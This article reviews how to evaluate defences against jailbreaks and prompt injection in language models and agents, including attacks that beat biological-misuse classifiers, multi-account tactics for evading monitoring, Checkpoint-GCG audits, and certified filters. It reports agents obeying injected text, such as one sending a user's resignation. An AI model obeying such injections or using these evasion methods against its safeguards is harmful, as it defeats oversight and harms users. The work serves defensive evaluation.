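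Davies and colleagues, who include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, attacked the classifiers that screen conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 for biological misuse. These classifiers are a much stronger kind of defence than prompts. The only feedback the search received was whether each attempt had been flagged. After months of work developing the method, they beat Anthropic's classifier with about 660,000 queries and $330, and OpenAI's with about 800,000 queries and $210.

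The attack costs very little money, but the flags it raises can get the attacker's accounts banned. The attack on GPT-5 ran on accounts exempt from bans, and Davies and colleagues say ordinary accounts would probably have been closed. If half the queries against Anthropic's classifier had raised a flag and each account had lasted for 100 flags, the attacker would have needed 3,300 accounts. Davies and colleagues recommend monitoring for patterns across many conversations, because judging each one separately is unlikely to stop this attack.

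Monitoring helps much less when the defence is easy to beat. If an attacker needs 14 queries, the developer has only about a dozen failed attempts to notice, and some of those will look like ordinary conversation. Bans and query limits therefore add most to defences that already require many attempts.

Limiting the number of attempts can still help a robust model. On Gray Swan's injection test, Anthropic found that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with a single attempt, compared with about 2% with 15 attempts. In a separate test on coding tasks, only 0.56% of attempts worked, but in 13 of the 40 scenarios at least one of 200 attempts succeeded. Adding a detector that inspects tool results reduced this to four scenarios. The attacker had trained on earlier models, so one that trained on Opus 5 might do better.

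Prompt injection is harder to control with bans because the attacker doesn't need the victim's account. They can practise on their own account or on a similar model, then plant the finished text on a web page. Anthropic warns that one such text can affect any agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents read the page and each had a 0.2% chance of obeying, about 20 would obey, whether or not there was a limit on how many queries each user could send.

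If a developer relies on monitoring, the claim of robustness applies to the whole service, so an evaluator has to test the service with monitoring turned on. An attacker who knows about the monitoring would know to work slowly and spread attempts over several accounts.

### Can anyone prevent prompt injection completely?

Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C warned that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated". He advises organisations to manage it as a continuing risk and to be wary of any product that claims to stop it. He adds that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

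Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared prompt injection to scams aimed at people and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Anthropic reported that an attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded 1.4% of the time against Opus 4.5 when it ran as a browser agent with the latest safeguards. The company called a rate of about 1% a "meaningful risk" and said that no browser agent is immune.

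OpenAI aims to make attacks steadily harder. It used reinforcement learning to train its own attacker model, which can read the browser agent's private reasoning, though outside users can't. In one attack this model found, the user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI uses such findings to retrain the agent and improve its other protections, including the safety instructions in the model's input. This is a sensible use of secrecy, because OpenAI withholds information that would help an attacker but still tests its defences against one that has it.

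David C puts more weight on limiting the damage. He recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's level. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do nothing the stranger couldn't do, even if the stranger knew the patch word for word.

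## What would count as a convincing robustness result?

When an attack on a patched model fails, either no working attack exists or the search missed it. Suppose that working attacks exist for a share v of the harmful requests in a test, and that the search finds one for a share s of those. The measured attack success rate is then

v × s

An attack success rate of 2% could mean that 2% of the requests have a working attack and the search found them all, or that every request has one and the search found one in fifty. The developer wants to know v, the share of requests that have a working attack. The test measures only v times s, where s is the share of those requests for which the search finds an attack, so a low rate is convincing only if there is good evidence that s is high.

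Defenders have the harder job. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender has to show that there is none. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares a robustness claim to a theorem and its evaluation to the proof. A reader who finds a hole in a proof can reject it without showing that the theorem is false, and the paper argues that a critic should likewise be able to reject a weak evaluation without first breaking the defence.

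### Hidden gradients in image classifiers

Researchers who attacked image classifiers ran into this problem years earlier. Their usual attack follows the gradient, changing the pixels slightly at each step. Some defences stopped this attack only by making the gradient useless. For example, if a program rounds pixel values before classifying an image, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack gets stuck. The images that fool the classifier still exist, but the gradient no longer leads to them.

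Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences presented at a leading 2018 conference as robust to white-box attackers. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Some of these used operations with no useful gradient, some added randomness, and some ran computations so long that the gradient became too small or too large to use.

The remedies were fairly simple. If a processing step barely changes the image, the attacker can run the real defence forwards but treat that step's slope as 1 when computing the gradient. If the defence is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many draws. With methods like these, Athalye and colleagues partly broke one of the seven defences and completely broke the other six, reducing those six classifiers' accuracy under attack to 9% or less.

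They also listed warning signs of a hidden gradient, such as a black-box attack beating a white-box one, or random guessing finding attacks that the gradient search misses. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof of robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, because the signs don't cover every way of hiding a gradient.

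Tests of patches have shown one of the signs. GCG had access to Mistral's weights but did far worse against the Goal Prioritization patch than PAIR and TAP, which used only the model's replies. The patch may not have hidden anything from GCG, which can be unreliable even without a patch, but the white-box search clearly missed many attacks that work.

Designers can test a defence adaptively and still miss attacks that work, as happened with image classifiers. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke all thirteen defences they examined, which came from leading conferences and almost all had such tests. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those the designers had tried. Designers had often reused an attack that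 broke an earlier defence without considering how the new one differed. Some had also chosen a loss that didn't track whether the attack succeeded, so even a perfect search would have failed.

No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated. This matters slightly less for patches, because adding the patch to the input already includes the whole defence in the loss. But the evaluator still has to choose the target phrase, the starting text and the search method, and a poor choice of any of them can make a patch look stronger than it is.

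### Planting a weakness for the search to find

Zimmermann and colleagues test the attack itself. They keep most of the defended classifier but retrain its last layer so that at least one image within the attacker's reach is certain to fool it. Then they run the original attack on this altered classifier. In the terms used above, v is 100% by construction, so the success rate measures s. An attack that fails to find such an image is too weak to support a claim about the real defence.

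Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, and the original evaluations of eleven failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and the team broke the remaining two. They also tried random guessing on the altered classifiers to check that the planted weakness wasn't too easy to find. Passing the test is less informative than failing it, because the real defence's weaknesses may be harder to find than the planted one.

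### An audit that used the developer's own checkpoints

Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, showed how much a standard search can miss on language models. They audited StruQ and SecAlign, which train a model to ignore injected instructions and so are not prompt-level defences. But developers had tested both with GCG, the search that many studies of patches also use. The attacker's goal was to make the model begin its reply with one harmless word.

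Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they fine-tune it. Early checkpoints are nearly as easy to attack as the original model, and later ones are harder. Yang and colleagues' attack, Checkpoint-GCG, works through the checkpoints in order and starts each search from the text it found for the previous one. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so a text that works on one is usually close to a text that works on the next.

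Real attackers don't have these checkpoints. Yang and colleagues assume access to them because they want developers to find weaknesses before release, without having to invent the stronger attacks that may come later. For comparison, they ran ordinary GCG on the finished model, first for the usual 500 steps and then for as many steps as Checkpoint-GCG had used on the same case. Each rate comes from 50 cases.

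| Model | Defence | GCG, 500 steps | GCG, equal budget | Checkpoint-GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 26% | 50% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 88% | 90% | 100% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | StruQ | 48% | 52% | 90% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 6% | 12% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 18% | 22% | 96% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | SecAlign | 32% | 32% | 84% |

Ordinary GCG succeeded at least 98% of the time on the same models without a defence, so the attack code worked. On Qwen with SecAlign, the extra steps didn't help, so the search seemed to have found all it could. But an evaluator who made both checks would still have missed most of the working attacks. On Llama with SecAlign, GCG broke 6 of the 50 cases and Checkpoint-GCG broke 44 with the same budget, so GCG's s (the share of breakable cases it broke) was at most about 14%.

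Yang and colleagues also looked for a single text that would work on many prompts. They optimised it on ten prompts and tested it on 198 others. Against Llama with SecAlign, the Checkpoint-GCG text worked on 75.3% of the new prompts and the ordinary GCG text worked on none, again with the same budget for both.

An attack with such privileged access is still a fair test, because the access is needed only to find the text, and anyone can use the text afterwards. Yang and colleagues' text also worked on a separately released Llama model with a newer version of SecAlign, although texts found on Mistral and Qwen did not. With the weights of both the original and the defended model, they did almost as well without real checkpoints, succeeding in 18 of 20 cases. Nasr and colleagues later broke StruQ and the newer SecAlign with no checkpoints at all, so the audit had found real weaknesses that outsiders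 could exploit without its privileged access.

Patches trained by search, such as RPO and DefensiveTokens, also go through weaker versions before the final one. Their developers could try a similar audit, but Yang and colleagues tested only fine-tuned models, so it's unclear how well the audit would work on patches.

### What an evaluator should report

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned the lessons from image classifiers into a checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They warn against following it mechanically, since a useless defence could satisfy every item and some of the strongest defences fail at least one. Most of the checklist also applies to prompt-level defences.

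The developer should start with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. For a patch, the threat model should specify the exact language model, where the attacker's text goes, how long it can be and how many attempts the attacker gets. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender to keep a secret if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. A new random marker for each request could qualify. A fixed patch is easy to replace, but it fails the second condition because attackers can readily extract system prompts.

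The attack also has to work on the undefended model. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, a paper from the security company LaunchSafe, injections on one of the three sets of office tasks succeeded 0% of the time both with and without the defence, so that test could not show whether the defence worked. The researchers found from the logs that the planted instruction had reached the small model, which carried on summarising, and they excluded that set from their conclusions about the defence. Faulty attack code can also produce a 0% success rate. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) blame many misleading results on unverified code, mismatched models and unequal budgets, and they built a benchmark that ranks implementations of gradient attacks under identical conditions.

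Adaptive attacks should do at least as well as transferred ones, because an adaptive attacker can always submit the transferred text. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking this for each example separately. If a transferred attack succeeds on a request where the adaptive search failed, the search missed a working attack, even if its average success rate is higher.

The evaluator should plot the attack's success rate against the search budget and continue until the curve levels off. If the rate is still rising when the test ends, it mostly reflects where the evaluator stopped. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking that doubling the number of steps makes no difference. This check is only a minimum requirement, because a different search may still do better. GCG would have passed it on Qwen with SecAlign, where its success rate stalled at 32% while another search reached 84%.

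One kind of attack isn't enough, because different searches get stuck in different places. A second method can reveal what the first one missed, but only if the two are really different. Testing only with the attack used to train the patch is especially risky, because the patch may be specialised to stop that attack. The evaluation by He and colleagues used six adaptive attacks, including a tree search, a genetic search and reinforcement learning, but all six were automated and black-box. People should attack the patch too. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies tell human attackers exactly which defences are running, and that academics spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand.

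With several attacks, the evaluator has to combine the results properly. Suppose that three attacks each succeed on 30% of the requests. If they all break the same requests, an attacker who can use all three succeeds on 30%. If they break entirely different ones, that attacker succeeds on 90%. The average over attacks is 30% in both cases, and so is the rate of the best single attack. The figure to report is the share of requests that at least one attack breaks:

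average over requests of (1 if any attack succeeds, 0 otherwise)

The undefended model needs the same combination of attacks and the same number of attempts, since repeated attempts raise its rate too.

A longer search also has more chances to exploit a judge's mistakes, so people should read the apparent successes and a sample of the failures. The evaluator should measure utility with the same patch that was tested against the attacks. Otherwise a developer could report the safety of a strict version and the helpfulness of a lenient one.

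Finally, outsiders need to be able to attack the defence, because designers who have spent months on it find it hard to want it to fail. Carlini and colleagues report that the team that broke the 2018 image defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them. Working code would have saved that time. Nasr and colleagues add that the defence should be easy for people to query by hand. The designers of a detector called JBShield reported an attack success rate of 0% in some settings. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) raised it to as much as 53%. They then tested their own replacement against adaptive attacks and measured a success rate of 7%.

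### Simple targets or whole systems?

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) think that tests like these measure too much at once. A jailbreak test measures both whether an attack can change a model's output and whether the new output is harmful, a question on which even people disagree. Some benchmarks also count copyright violations as failures, although some models aren't trained to avoid them.

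They suggest studying simpler targets alongside the realistic ones. An attacker could try to make a model use a slur, which is easy to detect, or to raise the probability of a fixed reply, which needs no judge. A developer could also train a model to reveal a key only when the input contains a secret trigger. The evaluator then knows in advance that a working input exists, as in Zimmermann and colleagues' test.

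Such a target would help replace a check that works for attacks on images but not for attacks on language models. An image attacker with no limits can always succeed by swapping in a different picture, so an unlimited attack that fails must be faulty. Schwinn and colleagues note that no automated attack on language models is that reliable, even with unlimited text. But the trigger needs careful design, because if a near miss earns no feedback, finding the trigger is like guessing a password, and even an excellent search would fail.

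LaunchSafe's June 2026 protocol takes almost the opposite approach, testing complete defences for agents against an attacker who knows the rules and tailors the attack to them. Besides optimising text, this attacker may forge the labels that record where data came from, persuade the user to approve a harmful action, or try to leak information past the rules. The evaluator records whether the forbidden action happened, how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes, how often it interrupts the user for approval, and how much the defence slows it down.

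The two proposals disagree most about standardisation. Schwinn and colleagues want open models, public leaderboards and well-documented attacks so that results from different papers can be compared, and they want reviewers to discourage attacks without open code. Tailoring an attack to each defence makes comparison harder, but Tramèr and colleagues' experience supports it, because no fixed attack would have broken all thirteen of their targets.

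The strength of a tailored attack depends on the skill of the person who writes it. LaunchSafe's own trial on Progent left it unclear whether the defence was strong or the tailored attack was weak. A simple target with a known solution could have helped the researchers find out. It makes sense to test a search on simple targets and a defence against tailored attacks.

Schwinn and colleagues discuss the main objection to their proposal, that progress on simple targets may not carry over to real attacks. People have got past well-trained models just by putting a harmful request in the past tense, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed. The problem is a little easier with agents, because a program can check whether a payment went out without judging any text.

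### What a mathematical guarantee would add

A successful attack proves that v is at least a certain size. A proof of robustness, often called a certificate, works from the other side and shows that v can't exceed some limit. Together they give

rate under the best known attack ≤ true worst-case rate ≤ limit from the certificate

A patch without a certificate has no upper limit below 100%, however many attacks have failed.

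Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, obtained a certificate with a method called erase-and-check. It uses a filter, a model that labels text as harmful or safe. The program runs the filter on the whole input, then on the input without its last token, then without its last two, and so on, erasing up to m tokens. If the filter labels any version harmful, the program rejects the input.

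Suppose that an attacker adds a suffix a of at most m tokens to a harmful request u. One of the shortened versions is then exactly u. If the filter would have flagged u alone, the program is certain to reject u ⊕ a, whatever the suffix contains. Write F(u) for the probability that the filter flags u, and E(u ⊕ a) for the probability that erase-and-check rejects the attacked version. The theorem states that

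average of E(u ⊕ a) ≥ average of F(u), for every a of at most m tokens

The evaluator therefore only needs to measure the filter on plain harmful requests, without running any attacks. With Llama 2 as the filter, Kumar and colleagues certified detection of 92% of the requests in AdvBench. With a small classifier that they trained for the task, they certified detection of all 120 test requests. Without the erasing step, the same classifier failed completely against GCG suffixes of only 12 tokens.

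But the guarantee covers only attacks that add at most m tokens to a request the filter already recognises. PAIR and TAP rewrite the whole request, so erasing tokens may never recover the original. The certified rates apply to requests like those in AdvBench. If the filter misses a new kind of harmful request, the guarantee does not protect against it.

Covering more attacks quickly takes much more computation. For a suffix of up to 20 tokens, the program checks 21 versions of the input. If the attacker can scatter tokens anywhere, the program has to try every possible set of erasures, which makes about 768,000 versions for a 30-token input with up to six scattered tokens. Kumar and colleagues' small classifier averaged 28 seconds per prompt in this setting, even on short prompts. Checking a random sample of the versions is much faster, and in the suffix case it still caught more than 90%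 of GCG attacks, but it doesn't provide the guarantee.

Each extra version also adds a chance of rejecting a harmless request by mistake. With suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the program still labelled 97% to 98% of safe prompts correctly, partly because the small classifier's training data included shortened safe prompts.

Erase-and-check is a filter, and its proof doesn't transfer to patches. The proof works because one of the checked texts is exactly the original request. A patch leaves the attacker's text in place and changes the model's probabilities in ways that nobody can yet bound for a full-sized model.

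### Rules that the model can't override

Developers can get a different kind of guarantee for agents by using ordinary code to decide which actions to allow. LaunchSafe's paper compares several such systems. Their drawbacks were measured in different tests, so they are not directly comparable.

| System | What the code checks | Cost | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Where each piece of data came from and who may read it | 77% of tasks completed under attack, compared with 84% undefended, and almost three times as many tokens | Information can leak through indirect routes |
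| FIDES | Labels for trust and secrecy | No headline figure | Data with a forgotten label counts as trusted |
| Progent | Rules for each tool call | 27% of tasks completed, compared with 45% undefended, in LaunchSafe's test | A language model writes the rules |
| RTBAS | Labels that follow data through the system | About a 2% loss of utility | A language model makes some of the decisions |

CaMeL's designers report no successful injections within their threat model. This is a stronger result than a low attack success rate against a patch, because it doesn't depend on the model refusing. Even if the model follows an injection completely, the code still blocks a payment that the rules forbid. An evaluator can read the rules to see what they permit, then concentrate the attack on the remaining gaps, such as wrong labels, rules that are too generous and any step that a language model controls.

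These systems can't stop an injection that only makes a summary misleading, since no forbidden action takes place. They also struggle when the task depends on untrusted text, for example when a user asks the agent to add any meeting mentioned in an email to the calendar. Some systems then ask the user to approve the action, but people who see too many requests stop reading them. Most published tests also use fixed lists of attacks. LaunchSafe builds products on this approach, but it acknowledges that limitation in its paper and describes its result as preliminary.

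None of this helps much with chatbot jailbreaks, where the attacker only needs a harmful answer and there is no tool call to block. A developer who uses a patch there has to rely on testing.

### Two hundred behaviours and no successes

Suppose that a developer has a suffix patch for a chatbot and wants to show that it resists jailbreaks. A reasonable test on 200 harmful behaviours could work as follows:

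1. The developer states the threat model. The attacker knows the patch, can read the model's weights, and controls everything before the patch up to a fixed length, but can't remove the patch or change the software.
2. The evaluators choose 200 distinct behaviours that played no part in training the patch.
3. They run every attack on the model without the patch. They also run it on a decoy patch with a planted exception, for which they already know a working input.
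4. They attack the real patch with a gradient search, a tree search, reinforcement learning and skilled people, and include the best transferred attacks among the starting texts.
5. They record the success rate at each tenfold increase in budget, with and without the patch, and stop only when further increases add nothing.
6. They count a behaviour as broken if any attack succeeds and a person confirms the result.
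7. They measure utility on ordinary requests and on harmless requests that sound alarming, then release the code and the patch.

Suppose the attacks break 180 behaviours without the patch and none with it. The patch clearly made a large difference to these attacks. Their true success rate p with the patch is probably below about 1.5%, by the calculation used earlier for 0 successes in 100.

This limit applies to the success rate of these particular attacks on behaviours of this kind. In the earlier notation p is v × s, so the limit on v depends on how good the search was:

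| Share of existing attacks that the search finds (s) | Highest plausible share of vulnerable behaviours (v) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 14% | 11% |
| 5% | 30% |

The 14% is the most that ordinary GCG achieved against Llama with SecAlign. The evaluators can estimate s with the decoy patch, but the real patch may be harder to search against, so the true s could be lower.

Yang and colleagues' results show how misleading the first row can be. When they tried an ordinary GCG text on the separately released Llama model, it worked on none of 198 prompts (95% confidence interval 0% to 1.9%). The text from Checkpoint-GCG worked on 63.9% of the same prompts. The interval was correct for the text they had tested, but it did not limit how often a better text could succeed.

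Testing more behaviours would lower the limit on p but would not fix this, because a search that gets stuck on this patch for 200 behaviours would probably get stuck for 1,000. The developer would learn more by testing against a different kind of attacker.

The developer could fairly claim that these attackers, with these budgets, found no way past the patch on this model. The result would not cover a new version of the model, a longer conversation or a stronger search. If outside attackers then used the released code to break 30 of the 200 behaviours, that would show that the original test's s was zero for those 30.
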